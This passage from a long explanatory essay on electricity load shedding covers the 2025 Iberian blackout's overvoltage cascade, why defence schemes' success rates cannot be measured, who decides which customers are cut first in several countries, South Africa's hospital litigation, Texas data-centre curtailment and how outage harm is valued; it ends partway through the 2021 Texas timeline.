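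The reason that lower exports raise voltage lies in the lines themselves. A line produces reactive power because it behaves like a long capacitor, and it consumes reactive power in proportion to the square of the flow. In simplified form:

net reactive power produced = BV² − XP² ÷ V²

V is the voltage, P is the power the line carries, X is its reactance, and B is its susceptance, a measure of how strongly it acts as a capacitor. An invented 400-kilovolt line with a reactance of 60 ohms produces 120 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) when it carries no power. At 600 MW it consumes about 15 Mvar more than it produces, while at 300 MW it has a surplus of about 86 Mvar. Halving the flow therefore leaves the grid with about 100 Mvar more to absorb, and voltage rises if nothing absorbs it.

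Little in Spain was ready to absorb reactive power quickly. Spanish rules had wind and solar plants run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output rather than in response to voltage. When such a plant reduced its output, it also did less to hold voltage down. Several conventional power stations absorbed less than their reference values. Red Eléctrica decided to start another gas-fired station in Andalusia, but the quickest one needed an hour and a half to start.

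### The last ninety seconds

From 12:32:00, voltage climbed across the country as large renewable plants lowered their output to follow their schedules and small rooftop systems disconnected. Then whole plants began to trip.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, with 355 MW of generation behind it |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations in Badajoz lose 727 MW of solar generation |
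| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces trip, 928 MW in total |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula begins to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link disconnects, and the grid collapses |

These times and quantities come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the briefing slides of the official investigation, except for the time the direct-current link was lost, 12:33:24, which comes from Power Magazine. The Granada transformer's trip shows how each step led to the next. The transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar, and when it tripped, voltage at the nearby transmission substation rose from below 418 to 424 kilovolts. This pushed other plants closer to the voltages at which their own protection would disconnect them.

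The parties disagree about who was at fault for these trips. Red Eléctrica argues that several plants disconnected while voltage on the transmission grid was still within limits. Gouverneur (2025) presents the investigators' factual findings in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, and gives a last reading of 434 kilovolts at one of the connections in Badajoz. That was just within Spain's limit of 435, but the corresponding limit in Portugal was 420. The investigators criticised many plants for protection settings that diverged from the rules or from what the grid needed. They also criticised Spain for allowing its grid to run too close to the voltages at which even a compliant plant could disconnect.

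Load shedding started only after frequency had begun to fall. Red Eléctrica gives the sequence:

| Frequency | Event |
|---|---|
| 49.5 Hz | Relays disconnect about 2,000 MW of pumps; a gas-fired station in the east trips |
| 49.3 Hz | Relays disconnect another 588 MW of pumps |
| 49.0 Hz | Relays begin to disconnect customers, including 1,402 MW of industry connected to the transmission grid |
| 48.46 Hz | The alternating-current lines to France open |
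| 47.79 Hz | A nuclear reactor trips, and three more follow within a second |

The scheme disconnected almost 4,000 MW of pumps and large industrial sites, plus homes and businesses on the distribution networks. The pumps and industrial sites alone exceeded the initial shortage, the roughly 2,500 MW of generation that Spain had lost by 12:33:18.

But the shortage kept growing. The lines to France had been bringing in up to 4,600 MW until they opened. Morocco's grid had also begun sending 314 MW north as its generators slowed, until its under-frequency protection cut the connection. Yet the direct-current link kept exporting 1,000 MW to France because it was in constant-power mode and had no function for responding to frequency. This cancelled out about 70% of the relief from cutting off the large industrial customers. Red Eléctrica says that RTE declined to activate a frequency function when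 the link was designed.

The blackout affected more than 50 million people. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, the whole load of both mainland grids. Restoration took up to 16 hours in parts of Spain and 12 in Portugal. According to Power Magazine, several attempts to restart regions from local power stations failed, and operators had to energise those regions from their neighbours.

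### Did load shedding make the voltage worse?

Disconnecting customers reduces the flow on the lines that supply them, so by the formula above, those lines produce a larger surplus of reactive power. The customers' motors and transformers also stop consuming reactive power. Both effects raise the voltage. This helps when voltage is low, but Spain's was already too high, and high voltage was tripping the generators. Relays that disconnected customers to restore the balance of power could therefore cause more generators to trip.

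Red Eléctrica says that this happened, and that load shedding spread the voltage problem from the south to the northern half of the country. The company is an interested party because it ran the grid that day and had decided which power stations should be available to control voltage. Its report puts most of the blame on generators. EPRI wrote its review for Iberdrola and Endesa, which own many of those generators and have the opposite interest, but it also says that load shedding tends to worsen overvoltage and speed up the collapse on grids with weak voltage control. EPRI offers this as a general observation and makes no finding about 28 April. A summary of the Spanish government's findings in Modern Power Systems says only that load shedding may have contributed.

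The mechanism is probably real, because parties with opposing interests agree on it and it follows from the physics, but its size is less clear. The diagram of causes in ENTSO-E's slides includes the loss of reactive power absorption by both load and generators. It does not separate load that relays disconnected from load that dropped off by itself, and it gives no figure for either.

Load shedding did not start the cascade, though it may have hastened the collapse or removed a slim chance of the grid surviving as an island. According to Red Eléctrica, imports from France peaked at 12:33:19.6, causing a loss of synchronism, and load shedding disconnected pumps and customers only after that.

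ENTSO-E's panel concluded that the defence plans had activated but could not stop the blackout, because the problem was overvoltage. According to Power Magazine, the panel also found that the schemes had met the requirements that applied to them. In the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe, while larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Red Eléctrica, too, says that inertia made no difference to the outcome.

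In 2021, the peninsula lost a similar amount of supply, and frequency fell almost as low as it was when the French lines opened in 2025. But voltage did not trip one power station after another, so each block of customers that the relays disconnected brought the grid closer to balance.

Overvoltage caused another blackout three weeks after Iberia's. On 18 May 2025, North Macedonia lost power after its operator had run the grid above its limit of 420 kilovolts. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the high voltage tripped every transformer between the 400-kilovolt and 110-kilovolt networks. Disconnecting customers would not have helped there either, because the problem before the trips was a surplus of reactive power, not a shortage of generation.

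### Defence plans for high voltage

ENTSO-E's panel wants operators to redesign their defence plans to also detect fast voltage changes and respond before ordinary protection starts disconnecting plants. The panel recommends switching shunt reactors automatically. Spanish operators switched theirs by hand, and at 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. The rest was available, but operators did not have time to connect it.

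Connecting a reactor cuts off no customers, so an automatic scheme that does so needlessly causes much less harm than a relay that sheds load needlessly. EPRI reports that RTE already automates about half of its equipment of this kind. In Sweden in 2022, a short circuit lasted seven seconds, far longer than normal, and automatic controllers switched 35 reactors and capacitors in quick succession. EPRI credits the controllers with helping to prevent a collapse.

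In Spain, such a controller would have had to disconnect reactors at 12:03 and 12:19 because voltage was low, and then connect them as fast as it could a quarter of an hour later. With voltage swinging by up to 30 kilovolts every couple of seconds, a controller that reacted too quickly could have followed each swing and made things worse, which is why EPRI stresses careful sizing and placement. Operators had already made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and EPRI doubts that people can manage such fast changes by hand.

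Large batteries could help by switching to charging at full power, which adds demand where the voltage is high, or by absorbing reactive power directly. EPRI also mentions the extreme option of deliberately blacking out the affected area to save the rest, but calls it very risky and hard to design. Red Eléctrica considers it impossible to guarantee that this would work on the Iberian grid, where power can take many routes and nobody can tell in advance how many substations an overvoltage will reach. Cutting off an unknown amount of generation and demand could create a second emergency.

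The panel's other recommendations would make conventional load shedding more reliable. Besides reverse-power blocking, the panel recommends giving control rooms a real-time view of the flow on each feeder. It wants transmission operators, distribution companies and power stations to rehearse emergencies together and to be able to hand over standard data within 24 hours of a major event. It also wants realistic tests of black starts and island operation every three years.

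The panel's advice is not binding, and checking whether anyone follows it is outside the panel's mandate. The investigation in North Macedonia led to similar proposals for that country's defence plan, according to AEA, an energy association. Under these proposals, the operator would plan for a wider range of days with low demand and high renewable output, when lines are lightly loaded, voltage is high and relays have the least demand to disconnect. It would also clarify how it coordinates with distribution companies.

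### Why there is no reliable success rate

The grid was still running at the end of three of the seven disturbances in the table, or three of ten if Turkey, Chile and the Czech island are included. These counts don't give the schemes' overall success rate, because investigators choose cases by how badly they ended. European law requires an expert panel only for incidents in the top two classes of a severity scale. If a relay disconnects a few thousand customers and prevents anything worse, there may be only an internal report.

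Suppose that, besides the ten known cases, there were 50 smaller ones in which load shedding operated and the grid survived. The success rate would be 53 out of 60, or 88%. But in some of those 50 cases, frequency might have recovered without shedding. If only ten of them would otherwise have ended in a blackout, load shedding saved the grid in 13 of 20 cases, or 65%. Only the ten known cases are real, so the true success rate depends mostly on events that nobody has counted and on what would have happened in them without shedding.

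That second problem would remain even with perfect records. When a grid survives after its relays act, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. Eastern Australia nearly provides that comparison, because it lost supply from Queensland in 2008 without load shedding and again in 2018 with it, but the generators' behaviour had changed in between.

Engineers can estimate what would have happened without a scheme by replaying the disturbance on a model with the relays switched off, which is the best method available. The Iberian panel used model replay to test the effect of extra inertia. The results are only as accurate as the model's assumptions about the generators, and generators that tripped when they should not have contributed to the disturbances in Italy, Turkey, Britain and Spain.

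Severity scales can also miss voltage and frequency deviations that matter for judging a scheme. An extract from the panel's report, reproduced in the blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), explains how the European scale treated the Iberian blackout. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds, but the scale counts such a violation only after 30 seconds. The fall in frequency was also too brief to reach the lowest class. The event reached the top class because it ended in a blackout. If the grid had recovered from the same voltages and frequencies, statistics based on those two criteria would have recorded almost nothing.

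Unnecessary load shedding is even harder to count, because the grid stays intact, as it does when shedding prevents a collapse. An observer who looks only at the outcome will count it as a success.

Some parts of a defence plan have a meaningful success rate. French reactors disconnect from the grid and run on their own often enough, partly in planned tests, for RTE to report how many attempts succeed. Nobody can test load shedding that way on a whole country, but operators can compare how much load each stage shed, and how quickly, with what it should have shed, without guessing what would otherwise have happened. Such checks after smaller disturbances would have exposed India's missing relays before 2012. In Britain in 2019, the comparison showed that the first stage shed less than it should have, even though the grid survived.

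The comparison depends on data that transmission operators often lack. After the Iberian blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) said that load shedding had worked correctly on the transmission grid, but that it did not have enough information to assess shedding on the distribution networks, where most homes and businesses are connected. Gouverneur reports that the European investigators struggled to get good data from several Spanish distribution and generation companies, and that some was still missing in October 2025. The Spanish government's committee relied on voluntary cooperation. Its report, published by La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office, says that only one of the 67 companies and other parties it asked agreed to let it publish the information they had supplied.

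## Who decides which customers are cut first?

In August 2019, British relays disconnected Newcastle Airport along with other customers. The relay on the airport's feeder acted automatically on a setting that engineers had entered long before, under a plan that several organisations had helped shape.

Engineers and regulators usually set, in published documents, how much demand the relays must be able to shed. Network companies choose which feeders to disconnect, mostly out of public view. Customer exemptions may come from legislation, a government official or a company's own practice.

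### How North America sets the total

NERC writes its standards through drafting teams of industry specialists. A team posts a draft, answers written comments, revises the text and puts it to a ballot. The voters belong to ten segments, which include transmission owners, generators, and large and small electricity users. A standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. Each segment that casts at least ten votes gets a full share of the weight, and a segment that casts fewer gets a tenth of a share per vote. If only two small users vote, their segment has a fifth of the weight of the transmission owners. NERC's board then adopts the standard, and FERC decides whether to make it binding.

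NERC's *Consideration of Comments on the Second Draft of the PRC-006-1* records who took part in one round of this process for the continent-wide standard on under-frequency load shedding. In April and May 2009, more than 120 people at over 80 companies submitted 45 sets of comments, representing all ten segments by NERC's count.

Almost no customers commented, though. One person, Edward C. Stein, commented on his own behalf as a small user. A member of the north-eastern group was also listed under small users, but he came from a company called Utility Services. The only group listed under large users was drafting a regional standard for Texas, and most of its members came from power companies, electricity cooperatives and the state's grid operator, ERCOT.

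The questions gave customers little reason to reply. They covered whether a continent-wide standard would make good use of regional expertise, which organisations should be responsible, and how to protect generators' equipment from a high ratio of voltage to frequency. None was about who should lose power first, although the last was open to any other comments. Stein answered yes to the first question without adding anything. Six of the 44 commenters who answered it said no, and their objections concerned scope, wording and procedure.

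In one exchange that touched on which places matter, Ontario's grid operator wanted the standard to cover only "widespread" events. The drafting team refused, because a widespread event might affect a large rural area with little critical load, while an event that hit critical customers in a compact city might not count as widespread.

Another dispute, over who should carry out the shedding, could have changed how precisely utilities choose whom to disconnect. SERC's drafting team wanted transmission owners to do it, because they cover wide areas and can combine the load of many small distribution companies. Distribution companies could volunteer to do it themselves, which the team thought would allow the most selective tripping. NERC's team made planning coordinators, which plan the grid over a wide area, responsible for the design and let them assign the tripping to transmission owners,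 distribution companies or both.

*Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding and Load Shedding Plans Reliability Standards* (2011), the proposal by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve the standard, treats the choice of customers as a separate step in designing a scheme. It notes that designers consider whether a load is critical and would typically exclude hospitals, police stations and fire stations from shedding. This describes normal practice, and the standard FERC approved the following year did not require it.

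FERC has to consider whether a standard is unduly discriminatory. But when a standard doesn't specify which customers to cut, FERC can learn little from it about whether utilities treat one neighbourhood worse than another.

### How utilities choose the feeders

Under the current version of NERC's standard, the planning coordinator designs the scheme and the companies that own the relays must provide the tripping. None of the fifteen general requirements lists an exempt customer or calls for checking who lives and works along a feeder. A company can use a spreadsheet of the load its relays control to show that it complies.

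Before planning coordinators finalise a scheme, they must answer written comments from transmission owners and the companies responsible for the relays, saying what they will change or why they will not. A hospital or a residents' association can also comment, but the standard does not entitle it to a reply. NERC rates failure to provide the required tripping as a high risk to the grid and failure to answer comments as a lower risk.

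If part of the grid separates and its relays act, the planning coordinator has a year to assess how the equipment performed and whether the scheme was effective. The assessment is a useful check on the engineering, but it doesn't have to cover which customers lost power or why their feeders were on the list.

So the utility chooses. Its engineers look for feeders that carry enough demand during most hours, have a breaker that a relay can trip, and serve no customer they regard as critical. People who depend on medical equipment at home are hard to protect this way, because a utility usually cannot keep one house supplied while it disconnects the rest of the street. Texas lets these people register their condition, but registration does not guarantee them electricity.

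Utilities also have to protect customers that the grid depends on. In February 2021, rotating outages in Texas cut power to gas facilities that were supplying power stations, which made the shortage worse. NERC's rules for emergency operations now require operators to identify critical gas facilities and prioritize keeping their power on when planning load shedding. These facilities get priority because they keep generators running, regardless of how much direct harm cutting them off would cause.

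### Priority lists in law

Several other places write the exemptions into law. EU Regulation 2017/2196, which sets the European totals, defines "high priority" grid users only as those with special conditions for disconnection and reconnection. Each transmission operator proposes a list of them, or the principles for drawing one up, and the national regulator approves the proposal unless national law already covers the matter. The regulation requires at least a month of public consultation on several other parts of the operator's plans, including contract terms and tests, but not on this list.

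In France, a ministerial order of 5 July 1990 gives priority service to hospitals, clinics and laboratories where an interruption would endanger lives, to signals and street lighting essential to public safety, and to industrial plants that an interruption would damage, especially those important to national defence. The prefect, who represents the state in each department, draws up the local list.

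Great Britain's Electricity Supply Emergency Code covers planned, rotating cuts during a long shortage. Sites such as major hospitals, airports and essential waterworks can apply to their distribution company for protected status. They normally also need their own supply line, because protecting a shared line would protect everyone else on it. The code does not cover relays that act within a second, so protected status would not necessarily have kept Newcastle Airport connected in 2019.

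In eastern Australia, each state's minister appoints a system security coordinator, who gives AEMO a ranked schedule of sensitive loads and the order in which it may shed and restore customers. For some loads, AEMO must get the coordinator's approval first. The national rules also require most customers with an expected peak above 10 MW to make at least 60% of their demand available for automatic shedding. This helps explain why most of the load that relays cut in August 2018 was at aluminium smelters.

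| Place | Who decides | Who is exempt | Is the list public? | How can a customer contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Planning coordinators set the amount; utilities choose feeders | Usually hospitals, police and fire stations; critical gas facilities get priority | Relay lists generally not; some utilities tell customers their rotating-outage group | Complaint to the state or provincial regulator |
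| European Union | Transmission operator proposes; regulator approves, unless national law applies | "High priority" users, defined nationally | Varies by country | Complaint to the national regulator |
| France | Prefect | Vital health sites, safety lighting and signals, some industry | Criteria yes; site lists generally not | Administrative court |
| Great Britain (planned cuts) | Government code; distribution companies assess sites | Sites in listed categories, normally with their own line | Criteria yes; site lists generally not | Application to the distribution company |
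| Eastern Australia | State coordinator; AEMO and network companies carry it out | Sensitive loads, ranked by state | Varies by state | No separate appeal for households in the national rule |
| South Africa | National codes; Eskom and municipalities apply them | Sites granted an exemption on application | Outage schedules yes | Courts |

A right to complain helps only if customers know how they have been classified. Most households learn that their feeder has a relay when the power goes off, years after the decision was made. Companies have good reason to keep some of this information confidential, since a list of critical sites and the lines that feed them could help an attacker. But a company could publish its criteria and the share of customers exempt in each district without identifying any substation.

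### South Africa's hospitals, schools and police stations

Automatic load shedding usually ends within hours, leaving little time for a court challenge, but South Africa's rotating outages went on for years. In early 2023, Eskom, the state-owned electricity company, was 4,000 to 6,000 MW short at almost any given time, and nineteen applicants went to court to protect particular customers. The applicants included opposition parties, trade unions, a professor of critical care and the head of a neonatal unit.

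The applicants originally asked for public hospitals and clinics, schools, police stations, water suppliers, telephone and internet networks, and small businesses selling perishable food to be exempt from load shedding. Eskom would spare these customers on its own network and instruct municipalities to do the same on theirs. Failing that, the applicants wanted the government to provide alternative supplies such as solar panels and generators. During the hearings they stopped seeking an order against Eskom and concentrated on the minister responsible for Eskom. The court's order covered only health facilities, schools and police stations.

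On 5 May 2023, the North Gauteng High Court found in *United Democratic Movement and Others v Eskom Holdings SOC Ltd and Others* (2023) that the state had repeatedly breached its constitutional duties. South Africa's constitution contains no express right to electricity, but people cannot exercise their rights to healthcare, security and education without it. Intensive care and operating theatres need continuous power. When rural and township schools closed for lack of power, pupils often lost their only guaranteed meal of the day as well as their lessons. Eskom conceded that load shedding causes human suffering and harms constitutional rights.

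The government argued that courts should not interfere with its energy policy. The judges left the national plan for new power stations alone but ordered emergency relief for a limited set of sites. They gave the Minister of Public Enterprises 60 days to take all reasonable steps to ensure "sufficient supply or generation" at public health facilities, schools and police stations. Under this wording, he could arrange an exemption where the network allowed it and provide a generator or another source where it did not.

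### The engineering objection

Eskom already granted exemptions from load shedding to sites that applied, but only if the exemption did not threaten grid stability and the site was not too "embedded" in the surrounding network. An embedded hospital shares its supply with its neighbours, so to keep it connected Eskom might have to spare a suburb or even a whole town, which would leave too little load to shed.

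A hypothetical city has 100 feeders of 10 MW each and must shed 200 MW for a long period. It rotates the outages evenly among the feeders that are not exempt.

| Exempt feeders | Demand left to rotate | Share of time each remaining feeder is off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 MW | 20% |
| 30 | 700 MW | 29% |
| 70 | 300 MW | 67% |
| 85 | 150 MW | Cannot shed 200 MW |

If each of the first 30 exempt feeders serves a clinic that uses 1 MW, the city gives up 300 MW of sheddable load to protect 30 MW. Everyone on the other 70 feeders, including people who depend on medical equipment at home, then has longer outages. Exempting hospitals alone might be manageable, but exempting schools is much harder because South Africa has more than 20,000 public schools, spread through almost every residential area.

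The objection is much weaker against the court's actual order, because a generator or battery protects a hospital while still letting the operator disconnect its feeder. It would be sound against an order to exempt every site by leaving its feeder on.

The government said that all public hospitals had generators, but the applicants disputed this. The judges did not need to settle the point, because the evidence showed that generators were often too small or ran out of diesel, and that hospitals bought the fuel with money meant for salaries and medicines. They also noted that the losses from load shedding, by Eskom's own figures, were far larger than the cost of better supplies, and that the lack of a budget item does not excuse a breach of the constitution.

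### What happened to the order

The minister and the president applied for leave to appeal, which suspended the order. They did not dispute that rights had been breached. The minister mainly argued that he had no power to generate electricity, and by then the president had given such powers to a new Minister of Electricity.

That September, most of the applicants withdrew the rest of their case, and the interim order lapsed with it. The court then heard a parallel case from the Democratic Alliance, another opposition party, which asked it to set aside the decisions to shed load and appoint an independent "special master" to supervise the government's energy plan.

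The North Gauteng High Court gave its final judgment, also titled *United Democratic Movement and Others v Eskom Holdings SOC Ltd and Others* (2023), on 1 December 2023. The judges declared that the state's failures had infringed rights including the rights to life, dignity, healthcare, water and basic education. They renewed the order for hospitals, schools and police stations, this time directing it to the Minister of Electricity with a deadline of 31 January 2024. They refused to go further because supervising national energy policy would have breached the separation of powers.

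The evidence suggested that little had changed in the meantime. The new minister said that the health department had identified 213 hospitals for exclusion from load shedding, had excluded 76 and was working on 46 more. The judges pointed out that an official had given the same details in March. The minister also did not mention any measures for schools or police stations.

The court refused Eskom and the government leave to appeal in May 2024, as The Citizen reported, and Eskom turned to the Supreme Court of Appeal. According to Business Day's *Eskom appeals to SCA after ruling it violated its constitutional duty* (2024), Eskom was challenging the two declarations that constitutional duties and rights had been breached. In October, the political party ActionSA, one of the original applicants, announced that the higher court had granted Eskom leave to appeal but refused the government. Beaumont,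 in *ActionSA Will Fight Any Eskom Litigation That Overturns Landmark Loadshedding Judgement*, warned that a win for Eskom would undo the protection for vulnerable people. That may overstate the risk, since Eskom was challenging the declarations, and the order to protect the sites binds the minister. But the order would have a weaker legal basis without a finding that someone breached a duty.

Sonae Arauco, an industrial company, tried to avoid load shedding by relying on a private curtailment agreement, and won an interim order from a lower court. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld Eskom's appeal on 18 December 2024 in *Eskom Holdings Soc Ltd and Another v Sonae Arauco (Pty) Ltd* (2024). It treated the national codes as the rules for sharing load shedding equitably, and held that Eskom must shed the load itself where a municipality fails to do so. A private arrangement affects everyone else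 in the rotation, because any megawatt one customer keeps must be cut from another feeder.

### Data centres and the new order in Texas

Unlike a hospital that shares a feeder with homes, a large data centre usually has its own substation, so a grid operator can disconnect hundreds of megawatts without cutting off any homes. It also tends to have batteries and diesel generators. Disconnecting a 500 MW site relieves the grid about as much as opening fifty 10 MW feeders.

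Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to sites with a demand of 75 MW or more. If such a site connects after 31 December 2025, its utility must have equipment that can curtail it when ERCOT orders load shedding. The law exempts certain critical industrial customers and gas facilities. In an emergency, large customers with backup generators may also have to run them or reduce their demand.

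The law separately requires ERCOT to create a service that pays large customers to reduce demand, with at least a day's notice. Legislators left much of the detail to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which split the rules among several proceedings, including one on connection standards and another on the paid service. Notice matters a great deal to the companies because a data centre warned a day ahead can move some of its computing elsewhere, whereas one that loses its supply without warning depends entirely on its batteries and generators.

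Other American grid operators have taken up similar ideas. PJM, which runs the grid in thirteen eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, suggested in 2025 curtailing new large customers without enough generation to supply them before others. After objections, it moved towards a voluntary version. In January 2026, its board proposed that new large customers either bring their own generation or accept earlier curtailment. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, has proposed connecting large customers sooner if they accept interruptions until the grid can serve them fully.

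Grid operators argue that data centres are arriving faster than anyone can build power stations and lines. If these customers accept interruptions in a few critical hours, operators can connect them years earlier without raising everyone else's risk of outages.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade association in the United States, called PJM's original plan discriminatory and questioned whether PJM had the authority to impose it. Data-centre companies generally prefer voluntary, paid programmes. They point out that hospitals, banks and emergency services depend on their computers, and that air-quality permits limit how long backup diesel generators may run. These objections are reasonable for frequent or lengthy curtailment, but weaker for curtailment of a few hours a year, which is roughly what the generators are for.

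Consumer advocates argue that households should not pay for power stations built to serve data centres, or lose power when those stations are late. PJM's independent market monitor went further in November 2025 and asked FERC to confirm that PJM should not connect large data centres it cannot serve reliably. Curtailing data centres early would protect households in an emergency, but it would not by itself stop a new data centre from raising prices during the rest of the year.

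Much of the disagreement is about whether existing customers have a better claim to electricity than new ones. Senate Bill 6 in effect gives them one, at least for very large sites. Its curtailment requirement applies to a data centre that connects in 2027 to handle hospital records, but not to one that connected in 2024 to mine cryptocurrency. A utility can easily verify when a site connected, but it cannot see what the site's computers are working on. Even so, the connection date is a poor measure of the harm an outage would do.

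Large blocks also create technical risks. In July 2024, a line fault in northern Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1,500 MW to switch themselves to backup power almost at once, and voltage rose. A relay that sheds that much load to correct a small shortage could cause the overshoot that load-shedding designers try to avoid. Operators would do better to curtail such sites in steps, before frequency falls, and leave smaller blocks to the relays.

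### How much of the order did anyone choose?

The total amount of sheddable load is chosen the most openly. Anyone can read the North American drafts, comments and replies, or the percentages in the European regulation. But the people who took part in 2009 came overwhelmingly from the companies that would have to comply. That is probably appropriate for a question such as how far frequency may fall, since the answer depends on generators and households have little to add.

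Engineers cannot calculate from frequency and inertia which customers to exempt, such as whether a school should rank above a food warehouse. France, Great Britain and the Australian states at least make a public authority answerable for the categories or the ranking. In North America, utilities make many of these decisions, although state regulators can step in.

Apart from the exempt categories, the order in which customers are cut depends mostly on where the breakers are. When France prepared for possible rotating outages in the winter of 2022–23, officials said that roughly 40% of customers would be spared because they shared a line with a priority site, although nobody had decided that they deserved more protection. If the other 60% have to provide the whole cut, each of them is without power for about 1.7 times as long as in an even rotation among all customers. People who live in city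 centres also tend to be spared more often, since hospitals and government buildings cluster there. The 2021 outages in Texas likewise affected some groups more than others.

When customers lose power because of how the grid happens to be wired, that becomes a choice once somebody knows about it and could change it. South Africa's Minister of Electricity put the cost of solar panels and batteries for the 137 hospitals not yet excluded from load shedding at 10.1 billion rand, while running backup supplies, mainly on diesel, cost 3.3 billion rand a year. At those prices, about three years of backup costs would pay for the equipment, and Eskom could still disconnect the feeders that supply the hospitals.

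## Does cutting the fewest megawatts do the least harm?

Regulators write load-shedding rules in megawatts because the effect on frequency depends on how much demand is cut, regardless of whose it is. But the same cut can do very different amounts of harm depending on who loses power. An hour's outage may barely affect one household, while a neighbour who depends on a ventilator could die.

Engineers, economists and lawmakers measure this harm in several ways, and each measure leaves something out.

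| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Megawatts cut | Demand disconnected at one moment | How long the outage lasts and who is in it |
| Energy not supplied | Megawatts multiplied by hours | Whether one street is off for a day or 24 streets for an hour each |
| Customers affected | Meters without power | Size, since a smelter and a flat each count as one |
| Value of lost load | Estimated harm in money | Harm that people cannot afford to pay to avoid |
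| Protected classes | Whether anyone on an exempt list loses power | Differences among everyone else |
| Equal sharing over time | How much each customer has lost over months or years | How badly each customer needs power |

### One shortage, four feeders

Suppose a utility has to cut at least 200 MW and can disconnect any of four invented feeders, but only as a whole.

| Feeder | Demand | Customers | Value of lost load |
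|---|---|---|---|
| A: smelter | 260 MW | 1 | $10,000 per MWh |
| B: homes | 110 MW | 50,000 | $6,000 per MWh |
| C: offices | 120 MW | 4,000 | $15,000 per MWh |
| D: homes and a gas compressor | 90 MW | 35,000 | $6,000 per MWh |

No feeder except A is large enough alone. Leaving out combinations that cut more than necessary, the utility has four options:

| Feeders cut | Demand cut | Customers cut | Cost per hour | Best by which measure |
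|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 260 MW | 1 | $2.60 million | Fewest customers |
| B and D | 200 MW | 85,000 | $1.20 million | Fewest megawatts; lowest cost if nobody is exempt |
| C and D | 210 MW | 39,000 | $2.34 million | None |
| B and C | 230 MW | 54,000 | $2.46 million | Lowest cost if D is exempt |

Minimising the megawatts cut would mean disconnecting 85,000 homes and businesses to spare a single smelter. If operators minimised the number of customers cut, they would disconnect the smelter instead, even though that cuts 60 MW more than the grid needs. Texas's later law on curtailing data centres has a similar effect.

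The cheapest option, disconnecting B and D, also cuts power to the gas compressor. If the compressor feeds a gas-fired power station, the station's output falls and the grid is short of power again. Disconnecting B and D reduces demand by exactly the required 200 MW, so after even a small loss of generation the utility would have to disconnect C as well, at a total cost of $3 million an hour. The $6,000 average for D's customers leaves this out because most of the harm falls on people elsewhere on the grid. Exempting D from disconnection is a crude way to account for that harm.

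With D exempt, B and C cost only about 5% less than A. If the smelter's value of lost load were $9,400 instead of $10,000, A would be cheaper. Such estimates are rarely accurate to within 5%, so the utility can't reliably tell which option does less harm.

The cheapest option also cuts power to the same people every time. If the utility alternated between A and the pair B and C, each of the three feeders would be off in half of the emergencies. The average cost would rise by less than 3%, from $2.46 million to $2.53 million an hour. The increase is small because the two options cost almost the same.

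### How economists estimate the value of lost load

The value of lost load is the harm from an outage, in money, divided by the energy customers would otherwise have used. Economists often start with surveys, in which they describe an outage's length, season and time of day and ask customers what they would pay to avoid it. A household that would pay $9 to avoid losing 1.5 kilowatt-hours on a winter evening values that energy at $6,000 per MWh. Economists can also ask how much compensation the household would accept for the same outage. People usually name a much higher figure, so the result depends heavily on which question economists ask.

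Economists can estimate what an outage costs a business by dividing the value of its output by its electricity use. For offices that add $15 million of value a year and use 1,000 MWh, the estimate is $15,000 per MWh. This method assumes that all work stops during the outage and that nobody catches up later, so it overstates the loss for many offices. It also leaves out spoiled materials and damaged equipment, so it can greatly understate the loss for a factory.

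Spending on backup power gives another estimate. A shop that pays $2,000 a year for a generator and expects it to supply 0.2 MWh a year during outages values that energy at $10,000 per MWh or more. But a shop without a generator may value its supply just as highly and be unable to afford one. Finally, economists can add up the losses after a real blackout, although these are hard to separate from the damage done by the storm that caused it.

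As an outage lengthens, the value of each lost megawatt-hour rises for some customers and falls for others. Suppose a factory uses 10 MW and loses $50,000 whenever its machines stop, plus $5,000 for each hour they are off. A one-minute outage costs it about $300,000 per MWh, a one-hour outage $5,500, and a ten-hour outage $1,000. A household may hardly notice the first minute, but after several hours its food spoils, and after a day or two in freezing weather its pipes burst and people may die.

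A smelter can follow both patterns. It can often stop for an hour without serious damage, but after several hours the metal in its pots starts to solidify. In the example, a five-hour cut at $10,000 per MWh would cost the smelter $13 million. If the metal solidified and repairs added $50 million, cutting A would cost about five times as much as cutting B and C for the same five hours.

A total blackout is also worse than many small outages combined, because people cannot go to a neighbour's house, a shop or a petrol station that still has power. AEMO's case for upgrading the South Australian protection scheme implied that a state-wide blackout would cost about 76,000 Australian dollars per MWh of lost supply.

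Valuing outages by what people would pay to avoid them also raises an ethical problem, because a rich household would tend to pay more than a poor one even if both would suffer equally. A utility that used separate values for each neighbourhood would cut the poorest one first. Using a single value for all homes avoids this, but it treats a healthy couple and a person on a ventilator alike.

### Four minutes in Texas

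Lo Prete and Rosellón, in *What Happened in Texas?*, describe the cold spell of February 2021 as a one-in-thirty-year event. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February. From about 10 p.m. power stations began to fail more quickly, mainly because equipment froze, and within three hours the grid had lost roughly another 6,000 MW of generation. ERCOT's operators first called on customers who had agreed to reduce their demand, then ordered utilities to disconnect other customers.

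| Time on 15 February | Frequency | Total load shedding ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.94 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.82 Hz | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.50 Hz | 5,000 MW |
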